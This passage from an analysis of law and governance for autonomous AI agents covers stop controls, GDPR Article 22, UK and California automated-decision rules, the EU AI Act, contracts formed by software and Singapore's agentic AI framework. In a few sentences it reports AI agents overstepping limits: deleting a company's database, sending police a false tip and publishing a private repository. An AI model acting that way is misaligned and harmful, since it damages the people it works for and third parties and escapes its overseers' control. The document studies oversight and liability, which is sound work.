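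Tests of the stop control should include work in progress. Closing the agent's window may leave its triggers active, so the next email starts it again. A complete stop turns off the triggers, cancels the agent's access tokens, ends current runs and holds any payments still in the queue. The company should also be able to do this from the accounting system or the bank, in case the agent's own platform has failed. Staff also need permission to stop the agent before they understand the fault. Knight Capital's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, which made the losses worse.

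*Always-On Agents* warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions it has already taken. If the Dublin agent stopped after the bank had accepted a payment but before recording it, the agent would treat the invoice as unpaid when restarted and pay it again. Before restarting the agent, someone should compare its log with the bank's list of payments and mark the invoices that the bank has already paid.

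## What does the law require when no person made the decision?

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done to people outside the company, and they may have a legal claim even though nobody chose the action. Data protection law restricts certain automated decisions about people, so a rejected job applicant would rely mainly on that. Contract and negligence law determine whom software's actions bind and who has to pay for them, so a supplier who received a false promise would turn to one of those.

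### A score that counted as the decision

The company's Dublin office must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies whether an email, a timer or an employee started the software. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

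An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to somebody else. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender that received its negative information turned her down.

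The court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan when the score was low. Because the score played a "determining role", the court treated calculating it as the decision. Otherwise the applicant might never get an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never invokes it. The judgment gives no figure for how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts as the decision.

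Suppose the Dublin office uses a hiring agent like the one described earlier, which ranks 400 applications overnight for a recruiter who reads the top 30. The agent emails rejections to the other 370 applicants before anyone arrives at work. Article 22 almost certainly covers those rejections, since the GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. If an outside vendor calculated the ranking, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the vendor may have made a decision too.

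The office would then need one of the three exceptions. Consent is doubtful because applicants are rarely free to refuse a prospective employer. In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 400 applications has a much weaker case for needing it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states, which emerged by March, appeared to have dropped the proposed change.

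### The UK's test of human involvement

The company's main office is in the UK, which replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A UK company may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions about people. It must tell them about the decisions and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if a decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

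These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance from March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system and its limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review has to happen before the company applies the decision, and for every person, so spot checks aren't enough.

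Designing an unattended workflow doesn't count as human involvement in its later decisions either, because the design comes long before any particular decision. Approval from a second model wouldn't count, however accurate the model is, because the test requires a human.

Employers often think they pass this test when they don't. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the resulting report, says most of them believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions. In one case study, a manager could see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager concentrated on the green candidates and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated,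 even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates.

Thirty employers are too few to give a reliable national rate, but the finding fits the evidence from coding agents that people approve most of what software presents to them. It also means that two applicants for the same job can have different rights if a person weighed one application but only confirmed the score on the other.

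The UK office could lawfully reject the 370 unread applicants under these rules if it provided the safeguards. For the rules not to apply, someone would have to consider all 400 applications properly, which would take more than 33 hours at five minutes each.

The ICO said in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations remain fully responsible for how they use personal information, and that automating complex tasks may build automated decisions into them, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. For example, an agent assigned to clear a shared inbox might reject a job applicant while doing so, although nobody set it up for recruitment. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, recommends mapping where agents may take significant decisions. The ICO is developing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

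### California's list of decisions

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. The rules apply to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

California's rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the ICO's. The larger difference is that California lists the decisions that count as significant, which concern finance, housing, education, healthcare, and employment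 or contract work.

A business must give notice before it uses the technology, and an applicant can ask afterwards how it reached the result. People can also opt out, with exceptions. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer one if it uses the technology only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The hiring agent starts running only when an application arrives, so it can't easily give the notice beforehand. The notice needs to be on the application form.

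| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | The same | A fixed list, which includes hiring |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, but stricter for sensitive data | Allowed with notice, and often an opt-out |
| The 370 unread applicants | The employer needs an exception | The employer must inform them, hear them and offer human intervention | The employer must give notice beforehand and explain on request |
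| Date | May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |

Discrimination law applies in all three places as well, whether or not a person reviewed the application.

### Why these rules mostly miss the invoice agent

These laws protect individuals, but most of the invoice agent's suppliers are companies. Even if supplier 212 were a sole trader, paying her bill or holding it overnight would rarely affect her as much as losing a job or a loan.

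The ICO's draft guidance distinguishes software that evaluates a person from software that applies a rule a human has already set. If a shop decides which payment cards to take, the software that rejects other cards isn't making a decision of its own. The same reasoning should cover the monitor that blocks any payment to an account not on record, because the company made that decision when it wrote the rule.

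It would be different if a model judged from the sole trader's emails and payment history that she was probably a fraudster, and the company then froze everything it owed her. The model would be evaluating personal information. The ICO gives freezing a bank account over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. California's list doesn't mention paying bills but covers pay for contract work, so it could include an agent's decision about a freelancer's fee.

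### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR applies to the use of personal data. The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build and run AI systems, and its heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Processing invoices isn't one of these uses, although a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI may apply to the agent's replies.

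For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

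A company that builds its own hiring agent has both sets of duties. A company that uses a general office assistant to handle job applications may also become a provider, because that use makes the assistant a high-risk system.

The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. An overnight run could therefore comply if somebody with the right training could detect a problem and intervene. A recruiter who is asleep probably couldn't do that before the rejections go out, so holding the emails until morning is safer.

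The logging duty is also fairly general. Providers must record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A log could probably satisfy the duty without recording which email started a run or whose authority the agent used.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own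 EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the 370 applicants in Dublin must rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### Contracts that nobody read

A contract normally requires both sides to agree, which is awkward when one side was a program running unattended. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

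Suppose the company lets its invoice agent place repeat orders, and overnight the agent accepts an offer of 5,000 boxes of paper. If section 14 applied, the company couldn't avoid the order just by showing that nobody had read the emails. It could still argue that the messages didn't amount to an agreement, because the section leaves the terms and other questions to ordinary contract law.

The same Act gives some protection to people who make mistakes when they deal with a program. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the program gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. The Act has no such protection for a company whose program orders too much, so the company would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

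Agents can also commit a company to another service's terms of use. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) warns that services revise their terms while agents keep using them, so a company's legal exposure can grow without anyone noticing. Kadaboina proposes that an agent record whether it understood and accepted each clause, and which clause it considered before each action. This record would be useful in a dispute, but it would still be the agent's own account. Human acceptance is a low standard, though. On a system Kadaboina once built for a consumer technology company, people spent a median of under four seconds on the screen where they accepted new terms.

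The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under it, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree whose action it was. Otherwise, it is attributed to whoever used the system to take that action. For the paper order, that would be the company, not the agent's vendor or the finance manager whose grant appears in the log.

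Under the Model Law, the other side also can't rely on an action if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. Suppose a supplier adds a £3,000 late fee to a £200 invoice after discovering that the company's agent agrees to any late fee. The supplier could hardly claim to believe that the company meant to accept. An ordinary overpriced order would be harder to undo, because the seller might have no reason to suspect a mistake.

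### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a surprise of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when the program couldn't get enough market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data. Quoine's software then automatically sold some customers' holdings to cover their debts, and B2C2's program traded with them at about 250 times the market rate. Nobody on either side reviewed the trades as they happened. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

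Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. B2C2's program couldn't know anything, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't expected these events or set out to exploit anyone's error, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach for cancelling them. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have allowed the cancellation because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

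The majority's approach depends on programs always doing what their programmers specified. It is a poor fit for an AI agent that chooses its own steps, because no person set the price the agent offers or its reason for accepting one. A court might look at what the company knew when it set the agent up, or at what its staff learned from earlier runs. The trial judge in *Quoine* expressly left open the case of software that could be said to have a mind of its own.

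### A promise from a chatbot

A company may also have to pay when its software gives people wrong information. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, so Air Canada refused to pay.

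Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, so the case is a useful example but doesn't settle the law.

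No employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, but that did not excuse the airline. The ruling depended on the care the airline had taken beforehand. If the invoice agent told a supplier that a payment was on its way, and the supplier shipped more goods because of it, a court could similarly consider how the company had tested the agent and whether it had ignored earlier errors.

### Harm that is neither a decision about a person nor a contract

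Many of an agent's most damaging actions fall outside both sets of rules because the agent isn't evaluating anyone or agreeing to anything. Examples include the coding agent deleting PocketOS's database, Claude sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and an agent publishing a private code repository.

Other law applies to such actions, but mostly after harm has occurred. Customers may sue for negligence or breach of contract. Under the GDPR, the accidental loss of personal data is a breach that an organisation may have to report within 72 hours. Crimes such as hacking or making a false report generally require knowledge or intent, which is hard to prove when nobody knew what the agent was doing. According to TechRound's summary, UK regulators hold that most existing rules already apply to agents, and that organisations are accountable whether a person or an agent acted.

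That settles who is responsible for the harm, but it doesn't require particular controls beforehand. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, and some industries have their own rules, such as the limits on automated share trading. But none of the rules on automated decisions or contracts described here would have required a person's approval for the PocketOS deletion or a delay before it took effect. They also wouldn't have stopped the £9,000 in duplicate payments to supplier 212. The company could probably recover that money as a mistaken payment if the supplier still had it.

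### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's government has published the fullest official guidance on agents so far, and it covers such actions. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry announcement from January, presents the framework as guidance and emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. The framework is voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law simply by ignoring it.

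The current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May after feedback from more than 60 companies and updated on 5 June. The framework assesses risk by what an agent can reach and change, how freely it chooses its steps, and whether anyone can reverse the result, so deleting a database counts as much as rejecting an applicant.

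IMDA recommends limiting an agent's powers before it runs. The agent should have only the tools and data its task needs, and no more authority than the person who grants it. Software, not the prompt, should enforce these limits where possible. In one of the framework's examples, the drug company MSD by default confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system. If an update adds an agent to MSD's accounting software, for instance, that agent can't start acting on the company's email.

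Responsibilities should be equally specific. Senior leaders set the permitted uses, product teams test and monitor the agent, security staff defend it, and users report problems. Contracts should divide duties between the company and its vendors. If a vendor won't provide enough information or control, IMDA suggests limiting the agent's use, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

IMDA recognises that people can't watch every run, so it reserves human approval for significant steps. These include high-stakes or irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. If the system can't reach the approver, it should refuse the action. The framework is less clear about payments. It lists them as irreversible, which would require the finance manager to approve all 200 daily invoices, but it also describes requiring approval only for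 payments above a set amount. The second reading matches the company's £5,000 cap and is the only one that would let the agent work overnight.

The framework also calls for regular audits of the approvals. A company can track rejection rates and response times, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

Most of the framework's case studies come from companies describing their own systems and give little evidence of how often the controls fail. At Dayos, which sells business agents, an agent handles the simplest 60% of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes fixes that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the riskiest 10%. A reviewer audits a sample of the automatic cases every two weeks. Sampling is reasonable for password resets, which are easy to reverse, but under the ICO's draft guidance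 it wouldn't count as human involvement in rejecting job applicants.
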